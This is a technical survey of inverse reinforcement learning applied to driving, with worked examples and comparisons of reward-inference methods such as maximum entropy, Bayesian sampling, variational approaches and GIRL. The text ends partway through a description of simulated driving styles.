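# Inferring reward functions from demonstrators who differ in skill or driving preferences

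## How can a reward function be read from the way someone drives?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of someone's behaviour to infer a reward function that represents what they are trying to achieve. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that maximise the total.

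Driving is a common example, mostly because people find it easier to do than to specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They add that they can drive competently but do not believe they could write down the weights. In practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difficulty with a car joining a congested motorway. A designer might give +1 to any action that brings the speeds of the merging car and its neighbour closer together, and −1 to any that moves them apart. This reward encourages the car to match speeds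 but not to leave a safe gap behind one car without cutting in front of the next, so the designer has to tune it further. Recordings of real drivers on entry ramps already contain a balance between speed and safety that the designer could use instead, if there is a way to extract it.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, was the first in machine learning to pose the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised every reward function that makes a given way of behaving optimal and derived three algorithms for picking one. Economists had already been working on a very similar problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this literature through work by Daniel McFadden in 1973 and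 Rust himself in 1987 on inferring people's preferences from their choices, and show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations.

### States, features and weights

Nearly all of this work describes driving as a Markov decision process. This consists of states (where the car is, how fast it is going, where the other cars are), actions (brake, accelerate, change lane), transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a collision ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as a collision now. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function, taking the other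 components as given.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it completely describes how someone drives. Its value is the average total discounted reward from following it. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Searching through all conceivable reward functions is hopeless in any large problem, so researchers usually restrict the search. They choose some features in advance, measurable quantities such as speed or whether the car has just hit something, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

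R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here φ₁(s) is the amount of the first feature in state s, and w₁ is its reward weight. Only k numbers are now unknown, rather than a whole function. But a feature left off the list cannot receive a weight, however much the driver cares about it.

The weighted sum has a second convenience. Add up, over a whole trip, the discounted amount of each feature, and average over the trips that a policy produces. The resulting list of totals, one per feature, is the policy's feature expectations, written μ(π). Since the reward is a sum of weights times features, the weights come out of the average as common factors, and the value of the policy is simply

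w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π)

A policy's value depends on the policy only through those k totals, its feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng use this to show that if a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two values differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values add up to no more than 1. The learner can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward function, without learning the demonstrator's weights. To estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations, one simply averages the discounted feature counts over the recorded demonstrations.

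### Why not simply copy the driver?

Behaviour cloning is a more direct way to learn from recordings because it skips the reward. A program learns to predict the driver's action from each recorded state. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes one of the earliest examples, ALVINN, a neural network that learned to follow a lane. The same survey notes that a program trained this way reproduces the demonstrator's errors and has trouble finding strategies that are not in the recordings. Traffic makes this worse. Abbeel and Ng point out that the pattern of cars is different on every trip, so blindly following an old trajectory would not work.

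A reward function might transfer to new conditions better than a learned policy. Arora and Doshi argue that even a small change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward function still applies and the agent can work out a new policy from it. Google Maps researchers took this approach in the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of. They fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captured how travellers trade traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and routes computed from it improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

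Inferring a reward from a driver's actions requires an assumption about how those actions depend on the reward. If that assumption is wrong, the recovered weights will be wrong too, even if they reproduce the recorded driving perfectly. Behaviour cloning does not need this assumption, because it can learn what a driver does without supposing that the driver is skilled or has any particular goal.

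### A model of imperfect choice

Two drivers in the same recorded state often act differently, and so does the same driver on different days. The simplest model linking reward to driving assumes that drivers always take the best action, so it gives such a record zero probability whatever the reward weights, unless the different actions are tied for best.

The usual repair is the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality or softmax. Write Q(s,a) for the total reward a driver can expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. The model gives the probability of the action as

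P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,a′))

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ open to the driver. Better actions are more likely, and bad ones are never quite impossible. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply choices follow reward. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the formula in this form, β = 0 corresponds to fully random behaviour, and as β grows without limit the driver becomes optimal. In between, suppose one of two actions is better by one unit of reward. With β = 1 the driver picks it about 73% of the time, and with β = 5 more than 99% of the time.

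Part of the justification for this formula goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, and *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a modern version. The argument rests on two assumptions. A better action is always more probable than a worse one, and the ratio between the probabilities of any two actions depends only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other actions are available. For three actions a, b and c, the differences in value from a to b and from b to c add up to the difference from a to c, while the corresponding probability ratios multiply. The function that turns value differences into probability ratios must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials.

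The argument has limits, which Pitis acknowledges. It needs at least three actions, because with only two, other increasing curves would satisfy the assumption just as well. It also fails when options are similar. For example, a driver who is indifferent between a fast lane and a slow one chooses each half the time. If the fast lane is split into two identical lanes, the formula predicts that the driver will choose a fast lane two times in three, though nothing about speed or danger has changed. Finally, Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, not as evidence of how people do.

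Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption about the driver, which changes what the noise means. In Rawat and Rust's account, the driver always picks the best action, but the driver's reward includes momentary considerations that the observer cannot see. If these follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, the driver's choices look to the observer exactly like noisy choices, with β equal to one over the scale of the hidden part. For example, if a driver brakes for a child whom the sensors missed, the braking appears as noise in the data even though the driver made no mistake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead interprets the model as capturing an inability to optimise the true reward. Treating β as a measure of skill assumes this second interpretation, and the formula alone is not enough to show that it is correct.

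### Two drivers on ten stretches

A very small example is enough to see how weights come out of choices. A road has ten stretches. On each of them a driver goes either fast, which takes 1 minute and carries a risk of 3, or slow, which takes 2 minutes and carries a risk of 1. Time and risk are the features. Both are costs, and a single number w between 0 and 1 says how the driver weighs them:

reward = −(w·time + (1−w)·risk)

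Going fast earns −(w + 3(1−w)), which is 2w − 3. Going slow earns −(2w + (1−w)), which is −w − 1. The difference in favour of going fast is 3w − 2. Nothing a driver does on one stretch changes what the next one offers, so the future is the same either way and drops out of the comparison. Putting the difference into the noisy-choice formula gives

P(fast) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(3w − 2)))

The two options tie at w = 2/3. Going fast saves one minute but adds two units of risk, so it is worth it only if a minute matters more than twice as much as a unit of risk.

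To read w from a record, one looks for the value that makes the observed choices most probable. Here that is the value at which P(fast) equals the share of stretches the driver actually took fast. Turning the formula round, with p for that share and ln for the natural logarithm:

w = (2 + ln(p/(1−p))/β) / 3

Set β = 5 for everyone. One driver goes fast on nine stretches out of ten. The odds are 9 to 1, ln 9 is about 2.20, a fifth of that is 0.44, and w comes to about 0.81. Another driver goes fast on only one stretch. The logarithm changes sign, and w comes to about 0.52. (That is no sign of a driver who cares about time and risk equally. The weights depend on the units of the features, and the options here differ by two units of risk and only one minute.)

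Now suppose nobody kept track of who was driving. The record contains twenty choices, ten fast and ten slow. The odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and w is about 0.67.

| Record | Fast choices | Minutes per ten stretches | Risk per ten stretches | Recovered w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast driver | 9 of 10 | 11 | 28 | 0.81 |
| Slow driver | 1 of 10 | 19 | 12 | 0.52 |
| Both together | 10 of 20 | 15 | 20 | 0.67 |

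The pooled weight describes someone about equally likely to choose either option on every stretch, and neither driver is like that. With separate weights, the model makes the actual record about 1,600 times more probable than it does with the shared one. The usual standard error for w doesn't reveal this problem, because pooling makes the estimate look more precise even though it describes neither driver. The error is about 0.07 for each driver alone and only 0.03 for the pooled record, which has twice as many choices, all on the steepest part of the curve.

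Feature expectations do not reveal this problem, because a coin-tossing driver averages 15 minutes and 20 units of risk, and so does a population split evenly between the fast driver and the slow one. Abbeel and Ng deliberately use this kind of averaging when they let an agent choose one of several policies at random at the start of a trip. The averaging is harmless for their purpose, but it removes information needed to infer what the drivers want.

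The error in a recovered weight can also be measured by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses by following the recovered reward instead. On every stretch, each driver's better option is worth 0.44 more than the worse one. An agent with w = 0.67 picks the worse option about half the time, so over ten stretches it loses about 2.2 units by either driver's standard. Arora and Doshi favour measuring the recovered behaviour by the true reward, as regret does, over comparing the reward functions themselves. Rewards that look different can lead to the same driving, while a small difference between rewards can lead to very different driving.

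### Many rewards fit the same driving

The basic difficulty is that many reward functions can explain the same driving. For example, if a driver receives the same reward whatever they do, every policy is optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any driving. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call the existence of a large set of rewards that fit the observed policy degeneracy, and they suggest preferring rewards under which that policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

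Many reward functions still fit after the constant reward is ruled out. If a faultless driver goes fast on all ten stretches, any w above 2/3 fits. Doubling every reward also leaves the best action unchanged. Rawat and Rust describe a less obvious family of changes, which assigns an arbitrary number h to each state and adds to every action's reward the discounted average of h in the next state, minus h in the present state. Along a trip, these additions cancel apart from a term that depends only on where the trip began, so the driver's choices don't change. But on a road where the same actions lead to different places, the original and altered rewards can make different driving optimal.

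Noisy choices remove some of this ambiguity, because they show how much better one action is than another as well as which is best. A constant reward predicts five fast choices in ten, so it fits a driver who makes nine poorly. But noisy choices show only differences in reward. If each of the ten stretches could have its own pair of rewards, there would be twenty unknowns and only ten probabilities to find them from. The example gives a single answer because it assumes two known features, weights that add up to one, the same weights on every stretch, and β = 5.

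That last assumption is common. Researchers use the same two-option formula to train language models from people's choices between pairs of answers, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a fixed β, standing for the overall noisiness of the feedback, as standard practice there. The paper proposes letting β vary with how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be.

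Drivers can differ in preference, as the two in the example do, with the same β but different w. They can also differ in skill, meaning how reliably their choices serve their own reward. Someone with the fast driver's weight of 0.81 but a β of 1 would have the same preferences as the fast driver but go fast on only about six stretches in ten. A more reliable driver with a β of 5 and a weight of about 0.69 would produce the same record.

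## Which methods turn demonstrations into reward weights, and how do they compare?

On the ten-stretch road, a one-line formula gave the weight w because going fast on one stretch didn't affect the next. In real driving, earlier choices usually affect later ones. A car that overtakes now will be in a different lane ten seconds later, with different cars around it, so the value of overtaking depends on everything that may follow. To test a candidate set of weights against a recording, a program first has to work out how someone with those weights would drive. This is the planning problem that reinforcement learning ordinarily addresses, and solving it once in a large environment can take hours. Methods for recovering weights differ mostly in how often they solve this problem and in what they assume about drivers' mistakes.

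### Matching feature expectations

Because similar feature expectations mean similar rewards, Abbeel and Ng search for a policy whose feature expectations come close to the demonstrator's, which they write μ_E. Their projection algorithm has five steps:

1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations and call them μ̄.
2. Set the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄. A feature gets a positive weight if the demonstrator produces more of it than the learner does, and a negative weight if less.
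3. Solve the planning problem for these weights. The new policy has feature expectations μ.
4. Move μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ.
5. Go back to step 2, unless μ̄ is already within a distance ε of μ_E.

The final μ̄ is an average over several policies, and the agent reproduces it by picking one at random before each trip. A second version replaces step 2 with a search for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. This version needs a quadratic-programming solver and converged slightly more slowly than projection on a 128-by-128 grid.

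Abbeel and Ng also prove how many recorded trips are enough, in the worst case, for the agent to earn nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. With ten features and γ = 0.9, a trip can earn at most 10 units, and about 12,000 recorded trips guarantee with 95% confidence that the agent comes within 1 unit of the demonstrator.

The guarantee covers the agent's performance but not the weights. For example, the fast driver takes 11 minutes over ten stretches and runs 28 units of risk. Suppose the algorithm starts from a policy that always goes slow, which takes 20 minutes and runs 10 units. Step 2 then gives time a weight of 11 − 20 = −9 and risk a weight of 28 − 10 = +18. The best policy under these weights goes fast everywhere, for 10 minutes and 30 units. The driver's totals lie exactly nine-tenths of the way from the slow policy's totals to the fast policy's, so the algorithm can match them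 by mixing the two policies, and it stops after one round. The resulting agent goes fast throughout on nine trips in ten and slow throughout on the other, and the reward function rewards risk. Requiring both weights to be negative would rule out this reward function, but the algorithm doesn't require that.

The algorithm has no model of mistakes either. A demonstrator's slips enter μ_E along with everything else, and the agent reproduces their average effect.

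### Maximum entropy over whole trips

The mixture of all-fast and all-slow trips matches the fast driver's totals, but so does a driver who goes fast on each stretch with probability 0.9. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this ambiguity. Among all the probability distributions over trips that match the demonstrated features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that adds the least further structure. If f(ξ) lists the feature totals of a trip ξ, this distribution is

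P(ξ) = exp(w·f(ξ)) / Z

where Z adds up exp(w·f) over every possible trip. It is the noisy-choice model again, applied to whole trips instead of single actions. Drivers may make mistakes, but a trip becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls.

The best weights are those that make the recorded trips most probable. For one trip, the logarithm of the probability is w·f(ξ) − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to a weight turns out to be the total of that feature which the model expects. Averaged over the recorded trips, the gradient is therefore

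gradient = demonstrated features − expected features

If drivers brake harder than the current weights predict, the weight on hard braking goes up. The updates stop when the predicted and observed features match, so this method also matches feature expectations, but it selects a single distribution. The function being maximized has only one peak, so the starting point does not matter. An early application learned route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxis.

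The derivation is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, the formula makes lucky trips too probable, as if drivers could choose the outcome. Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 with a version in which each choice depends only on what has happened so far.

Z takes the most computation. The ten-stretch road allows 1,024 trips, and on a small map it is still feasible to compute Z by running a planning computation at every gradient step. A car moving continuously through a roundabout has infinitely many possible trajectories, so methods for real traffic have to approximate Z.

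### Maximum likelihood over single actions

The noisy-choice model can also score each action separately. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the probabilities P(a|s) of all the recorded actions and adjust the weights to raise the logarithm of the product. Let Φ(s,a) be the feature totals that follow if the driver takes action a and drives optimally afterwards. Each recorded action then contributes

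β·(Φ(s,a) − Σ P(b|s)·Φ(s,b))

to the gradient, where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the driver. This is again the features of what the driver did, minus the features the model expected.

Take the fast driver with β = 5 and a first guess of w = 2/3. At this guess the model predicts five fast choices in ten, and so 15 minutes and 20 units of risk. The driver actually took 11 minutes and ran 28 units. Raising w makes time more costly and risk less so, which gives a gradient of

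5 × [(15 − 11) + (28 − 20)] = 60

With a step size of 0.002, w rises from 0.667 to 0.787. The predicted share of fast choices rises from 0.50 to 0.86, and the log-likelihood from −6.93 to −3.33. The gradient there is only about 6, so the next step raises w only to 0.799. Later steps move w slowly towards 0.813, where the log-likelihood peaks at −3.25. A step size of 0.01 would have moved w to 1.27, outside the permitted range.

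When a driver's actions affect what happens later, the weights affect Q by changing both the reward and the best way to drive afterwards. Gergely Neu and Csaba Szepesvári showed in 2007 that the derivative of Q with respect to the weights is nevertheless Φ almost everywhere. Computing Φ and Q still requires solving the planning problem at each step. Ratia and colleagues tried two shortcuts, one of which was to look only one step ahead.

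They tested the maximum-likelihood method on a sailing simulator in which a boat must reach a goal as quickly as possible and sailing into the wind carries an enormous penalty. With 5,120 demonstrated trips, the agent's total reward was −11.76, the same as the demonstrator's. Policy matching, an older method that minimises squared differences between action probabilities, scored −1,630, and a feature-matching method called MWAL scored −15,440. The policy-matching agent still chose the demonstrator's action in 91% of states, compared with 94% for the maximum-likelihood agent, and most of its lost reward came from a few turns into the wind. A model of a driver could likewise match most of the driver's actions and still make a few serious errors. The one-step shortcut reduced computing time from 332 to 35 seconds without lowering the maximum-likelihood agent's reward, but MWAL failed on the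 grid tests when it used the shortcut.

These were small problems with a single demonstrator, and the competing methods were from 2007. The comparison is less relevant now, but the likelihood is still used. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used it to separate drivers with different intentions, and the Bayesian methods also start from it.

### Sampling from a distribution over rewards

Ten choices cannot fix a weight exactly. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps every reward function in play and gives each a probability,

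P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

where P(R), the prior, states how plausible each reward was before anyone looked at the recordings. The result is the posterior. Suppose that every w between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After nine fast choices out of ten, the most plausible value is still 0.81, but the central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.71 to 0.98. It stretches further upwards than downwards because ten choices can hardly distinguish a driver who goes fast nine times in ten from one who does so 99 times in a hundred.

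For larger problems the posterior has no formula, so researchers draw samples from it. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced the original algorithm, PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that takes a random walk through reward functions. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward, solves the planning problem to get the new Q-values, and uses them to compute how probable the recorded actions would be. It then accepts or rejects the change at random, favouring more probable rewards. In the long run the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability.

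PolicyWalk may take thousands of steps and must solve a planning problem at each. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) points out that training one deep network to estimate Q-values can take hours, so repeating it thousands of times is infeasible. The paper adds that PolicyWalk and its extensions assume a finite set of states and a reward that is a weighted sum of hand-made features.

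Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated planning by turning the calculation round. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and then works out which reward they imply:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × average over next states s′ of [max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)]

Computing Q-values from rewards requires planning over all future steps, whereas recovering rewards from Q-values takes one subtraction. ValueWalk therefore samples Q-values, using them to compute the likelihood of the recorded actions and using the rewards they imply to compute the prior probability. This calculation also has a usable gradient, so ValueWalk can sample with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which takes long steps guided by the gradient instead of short random ones.

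On a grid with 9 states, PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds for each effectively independent sample and ValueWalk took 0.20. With 144 states, they took 246 and 0.77 seconds, a ratio of about 320. Part of that speedup comes from ValueWalk's longer steps. A version of PolicyWalk with the same long steps took 18 seconds, so reversing the calculation accounts for the remaining factor of about 24. The two methods produced statistically indistinguishable posteriors. The demonstrator always headed for a final square that ended the trip, which could mean either that this square was attractive or that the others were unpleasant. The posterior showed this ambiguity, which a single reward estimate would have hidden.

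Besides supporting caution, a posterior can also help decide which demonstrations to collect and when to stop. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses one to choose which situation a person should demonstrate next, and to judge when an agent's regret is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. The paper also notes that an agent can do better than a noisy demonstrator. The fast driver goes slow on one stretch in ten and loses 0.44 units as a result, while an agent that plans with w = 0.81 goes fast every time. Like most work in this area, the paper assumes that β is known.

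### Fitting an approximate distribution

Variational inference fits a distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it with a random walk. One chooses a convenient family of distributions, usually Gaussian, and adjusts the parameters to get as close as possible to the posterior. This is much faster than sampling, but the result is limited to shapes in the chosen family.

Chan and van der Schaar built the first such method for this problem, AVRIL. It trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state or action, and the other outputs Q-values. Training maximises the sum of three terms:

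- the log-probability of the recorded actions under the Q-values;
- minus the distance between the reward distribution and the prior (the Kullback–Leibler divergence);
- λ times the log-probability, under the reward distribution, of the reward that the Q-values imply.

Only the last term links the two networks. AVRIL never solves a separate planning problem and needs no simulator. This suited its main application, intensive-care records, because nobody can let a partly trained program experiment on patients.

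AVRIL has a distribution over rewards but only one set of Q-values. Each reward function has its own optimal Q-values, so tying the whole distribution to one set makes the distribution too narrow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) introduces QVIRL, a method that puts the distribution on the Q-values instead. A network outputs a mean and a spread for each Q-value, plus a set of coordinates from which the method computes how strongly any two Q-values vary together. These correlations matter because choices show only differences in value, so the recordings may leave the overall level of the Q-values very uncertain.

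The reward distribution then follows from the same subtraction that ValueWalk uses. One difficulty is that the largest of several Gaussian quantities is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL approximates it with a Gaussian of matching mean and variance, a technique from 1961, and uses a similar shortcut for the noisy-choice probabilities. It minimises

−Σ log P(a|s) + distance of the reward distribution from the prior

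QVIRL removes AVRIL's λ, which was hard to set. On a grid of nine squares, raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 left AVRIL with almost no uncertainty about eight of the nine rewards, while lowering it to 0.1 left the estimates close to the prior. In continuous environments, QVIRL still needs a tuned coefficient to balance the demonstrations against the prior.

### Gradients that vanish at the right weights

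A driver who serves their own reward perfectly cannot gain by driving slightly differently. Matteo Pirotta and Marcello Restelli turned this observation into a method in 2016, Gradient Inverse Reinforcement Learning or GIRL, which works from recordings alone. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, describe the procedure and improve it. It starts with behaviour cloning, which fits a policy with adjustable parameters θ to the demonstrations. From the same recordings, it estimates how much each feature's expected total would change if each parameter moved a little. The results form a matrix, the Jacobian ∇ψ, with a row for each parameter and a column for each feature. GIRL then looks for weights w, none negative and adding up to 1, that bring

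∇ψ(θ)·w

as close to zero as possible. At such weights, any small change in the driving gains as much on some features as it loses on others.

With few recordings, the entries of the Jacobian are noisy, and there may be no weights whose product with the Jacobian is exactly zero. Σ-GIRL, Ramponi and colleagues' version, adjusts the Jacobian until such weights exist. It changes uncertain entries freely and well-measured entries only a little, using a matrix Σ that records these uncertainties. If Σ is accurate and only one set of weights fits, an upper bound on the expected error halves when the number of recordings quadruples.

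With 30 demonstrations in a continuous grid, Σ-GIRL recovered reward weights very close to the true ratio of 1 : 100 : 0. GIRL also did well, and two other methods that avoid repeated planning did much worse. Ramponi and colleagues designed Σ-GIRL as a component for sorting demonstrators by intention. One of their motivating examples is a set of recordings of car drivers, a setting where trial and error would be dangerous.

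Assuming that drivers are optimal can give badly wrong weights on the ten-stretch road. If a driver is described by one parameter, the share of stretches taken fast, raising that share changes the reward at a rate of 3w − 2 per stretch. Whatever the share, this rate is zero only at the tie, w = 2/3. The fast driver and the slow driver therefore both get an estimate of 0.67, because a driver who mixes fast and slow stretches can be optimal only if the two are equally good. In the continuous tests of Ramponi and colleagues, the demonstrators' actions varied randomly, with a fixed spread around an adjustable average, and that average could be optimal despite the variation. GIRL therefore suits drivers whose variation resembles unsteady steering better than drivers who sometimes choose the worse manoeuvre.

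### Assumptions and costs

| Method | Assumption about mistakes | Planning problem | Model of the environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (2004) | None; slips count like any other driving | Once per round | Model or simulator | Policies that match the features; weights unreliable |
| Maximum entropy (2008) | Worse trips are exponentially rarer | At every gradient step | Model | One set of weights |
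| Maximum likelihood over actions | Worse actions are exponentially rarer; β known | At every gradient step | Model | One set of weights |
| PolicyWalk (2007) | Same as maximum likelihood | At every proposed reward | Model | Distribution over rewards |
| ValueWalk (2024) | Same | Never | Helpful; recorded transitions can stand in | Distribution over rewards and Q-values |
| AVRIL (2021) | Same | Never | Not needed | Distribution over rewards, one set of Q-values |
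| QVIRL (2026) | Same | Never | Helpful; recorded transitions can stand in | Distribution over rewards and Q-values |
| GIRL and Σ-GIRL (2016, 2020) | Policy optimal within its family | Never | Not needed | One set of weights |

"Never" refers to recovering the reward; an agent that uses the recovered reward on a new road still has to plan there once. Methods without a model also learn little about places the demonstrators avoided. On a small grid, AVRIL gave a dangerous square about the same reward as its neighbours because no demonstration entered it. Methods that used a model could infer the danger from the demonstrators' detour around the square.

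### Tests of the Bayesian methods

Bajgar and colleagues (2024) compared ValueWalk with AVRIL on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft. They trained agents from 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 demonstrations and averaged each agent's reward over 300 attempts. With 15 demonstrations, both methods came close to the demonstrator's performance, but ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to get there. With little data, AVRIL could assign high confidence to wrong predictions. On the spacecraft task, which has four possible actions, it initially gave the demonstrator's actions in new recordings a typical probability of about 1 in 20,000. However, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took between 1 and 5 minutes.

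QVIRL has since made that choice less stark. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) generated 100 random 64-square grids, with five short demonstrations on each, and used ValueWalk's samples as the reference for the true posterior. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Agent's reward (0 = random, 100 = optimal) |
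|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

AVRIL's agent did worse than random driving, although a more cautious policy from the same posterior scored 37. QVIRL's developers ran this comparison, but they helped AVRIL by choosing its λ on ten extra grids where they could check it against the reference. QVIRL was weaker in the worst tenth of cases under the reference posterior, where its cautious agent scored 50 and ValueWalk's scored 62.

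The margins shrank on larger tasks. One was a simulated multi-lane highway, where the reward favoured speed and the right-hand lane and penalised crashes. AVRIL, behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn, which learns a single set of Q-values, all reached the demonstrator's level there with three demonstrations, while QVIRL needed fewer and varied less from run to run. On the video game Pong, learned from raw images, QVIRL scored 19.7, IQ-Learn 20.0 and behaviour cloning 19.1. On Space Invaders, they scored 701, 740 and 597 respectively. These results give little reason to prefer QVIRL to IQ-Learn if the only goal is an agent that performs well on the demonstrated task. QVIRL's advantage is that it also supplies a distribution over rewards at this scale.

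In all these experiments, QVIRL received the β that had generated the demonstrations, but β is unknown for real drivers. In a separate test on grids, the researchers paired demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to optimal, with learners that assumed each of the four values. Slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it, and with very few demonstrations an underestimate gave the best results. The researchers leave estimating β along with the reward to future work.

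An error in β can go unnoticed until the road changes. The record of nine fast choices in ten gives w = 0.91 assuming β = 3 and w = 0.74 assuming β = 10. Both values are above the threshold of 2/3, so both agents go fast on every stretch. If going fast added four units of risk instead of two, the threshold would rise to 0.8. The agent with w = 0.91 would still go fast, but the agent with w = 0.74 would slow down.

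### A comparison on real traffic

*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested maximum entropy more directly on road driving, using recordings from two American roundabouts. The data included 113 trips by cars driving freely (80 for training, 33 for testing) and 233 pairs of cars in which one merged in front of or behind the other (150 for training, 83 for testing). The features were squared deviation from the speed limit, squared forward and sideways accelerations, and squared jerk (the rate at which forward acceleration changes). Merging added two measures of how close the cars would come.

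Their method estimates Z from a sample of plausible trajectories. A planner generates collision-free paths, smooths them so that a car could follow them, and tries a range of speeds on each, so that the car yields in some trajectories and goes first in others. The program resamples these trajectories to spread them evenly over the feature values. Without this step, a cluster of near-identical trajectories would get too much probability, just as splitting a fast lane in two made going fast look more likely. The program creates the sample once and reweights it at each gradient step.

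The three comparison methods also use maximum entropy. CIOC approximates the reward around each recorded trajectory with a quadratic function, which makes Z easy to compute. Opt-IRL replaces Z with the contribution of the single best trajectory. Guided cost learning (GCL) trains neural networks for the reward and the policy, without hand-made features. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual trajectories.

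| Method | Free driving | Merging | Free driving, new road | Merging, new road | Training time in minutes (free, merging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling-based | 0.21 | 0.066 | 0.74 | 0.072 | 6, 5 |
| CIOC | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 60, 90 |
| Opt-IRL | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 1,800, 1,260 |
| GCL | 3.73 | 1.53 | 46.70 | 4.69 | 40, 30 |

In free driving, the sampling-based method is slightly more accurate than CIOC and much faster. The neural network's failure is weak evidence about neural networks in general because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, 80 trips is a tiny training set for one. The sampling-based method also gave the recorded trips the highest likelihood in both settings, but that measure is less neutral because it scored every method against trajectories from the sampling-based method's own sampler. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) report that another group had used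 inverse reinforcement learning on vehicles in heavy real traffic by 2022, but that such large-scale systems generally still return a single reward function.

Forward acceleration has the largest weight in both settings, and the weight on jerk relative to it drops from 0.363 in free driving to 0.007 in merging. But Wu and colleagues divided each feature by its largest value in the data, so the units may differ between the two roundabouts and the weights may not be directly comparable. The weights also cannot show how much drivers would give up to avoid a crash, because the reward contains no direct penalty for one and every sampled path was collision-free.

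Wu and colleagues assume that one roughly consistent reward explains all the recordings, and they describe the outcome as "essentially an averaged result". The errors could have been this low even if the drivers differed, because the model's alternatives to each recorded trip share its start and goal, which limits how far a prediction can be from the actual trip. If the roundabout had equal numbers of hurried and cautious drivers, the fitted weights could have fallen between those of the two groups, as the pooled weight did on the ten-stretch road.

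## Can the style of a known driver be recovered?

If every recording is labeled with its driver's name, the methods of the previous section can be applied to each driver separately, without averaging hurried and cautious drivers together. On the ten-stretch road, this gives w = 0.81 and w = 0.52 instead of the pooled 0.67. But each reward must then be inferred from one person's driving, which in some datasets lasts about a minute, while a common reward can use everyone's.

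### Five styles in a simulator

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng tested their feature-matching algorithm on driving styles, with one of them as the only driver. In their simulator, a car travels along a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic. The driver controls only the car's position, which can be in any of the three lanes or off the road to the left or right. Since the car cannot slow down, avoiding a collision sometimes means leaving the road. The reward had 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for its distance to the nearest car in the same lane, where zero distance meant a collision.

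The author drove for two minutes in each of five styles:

- Nice: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road.
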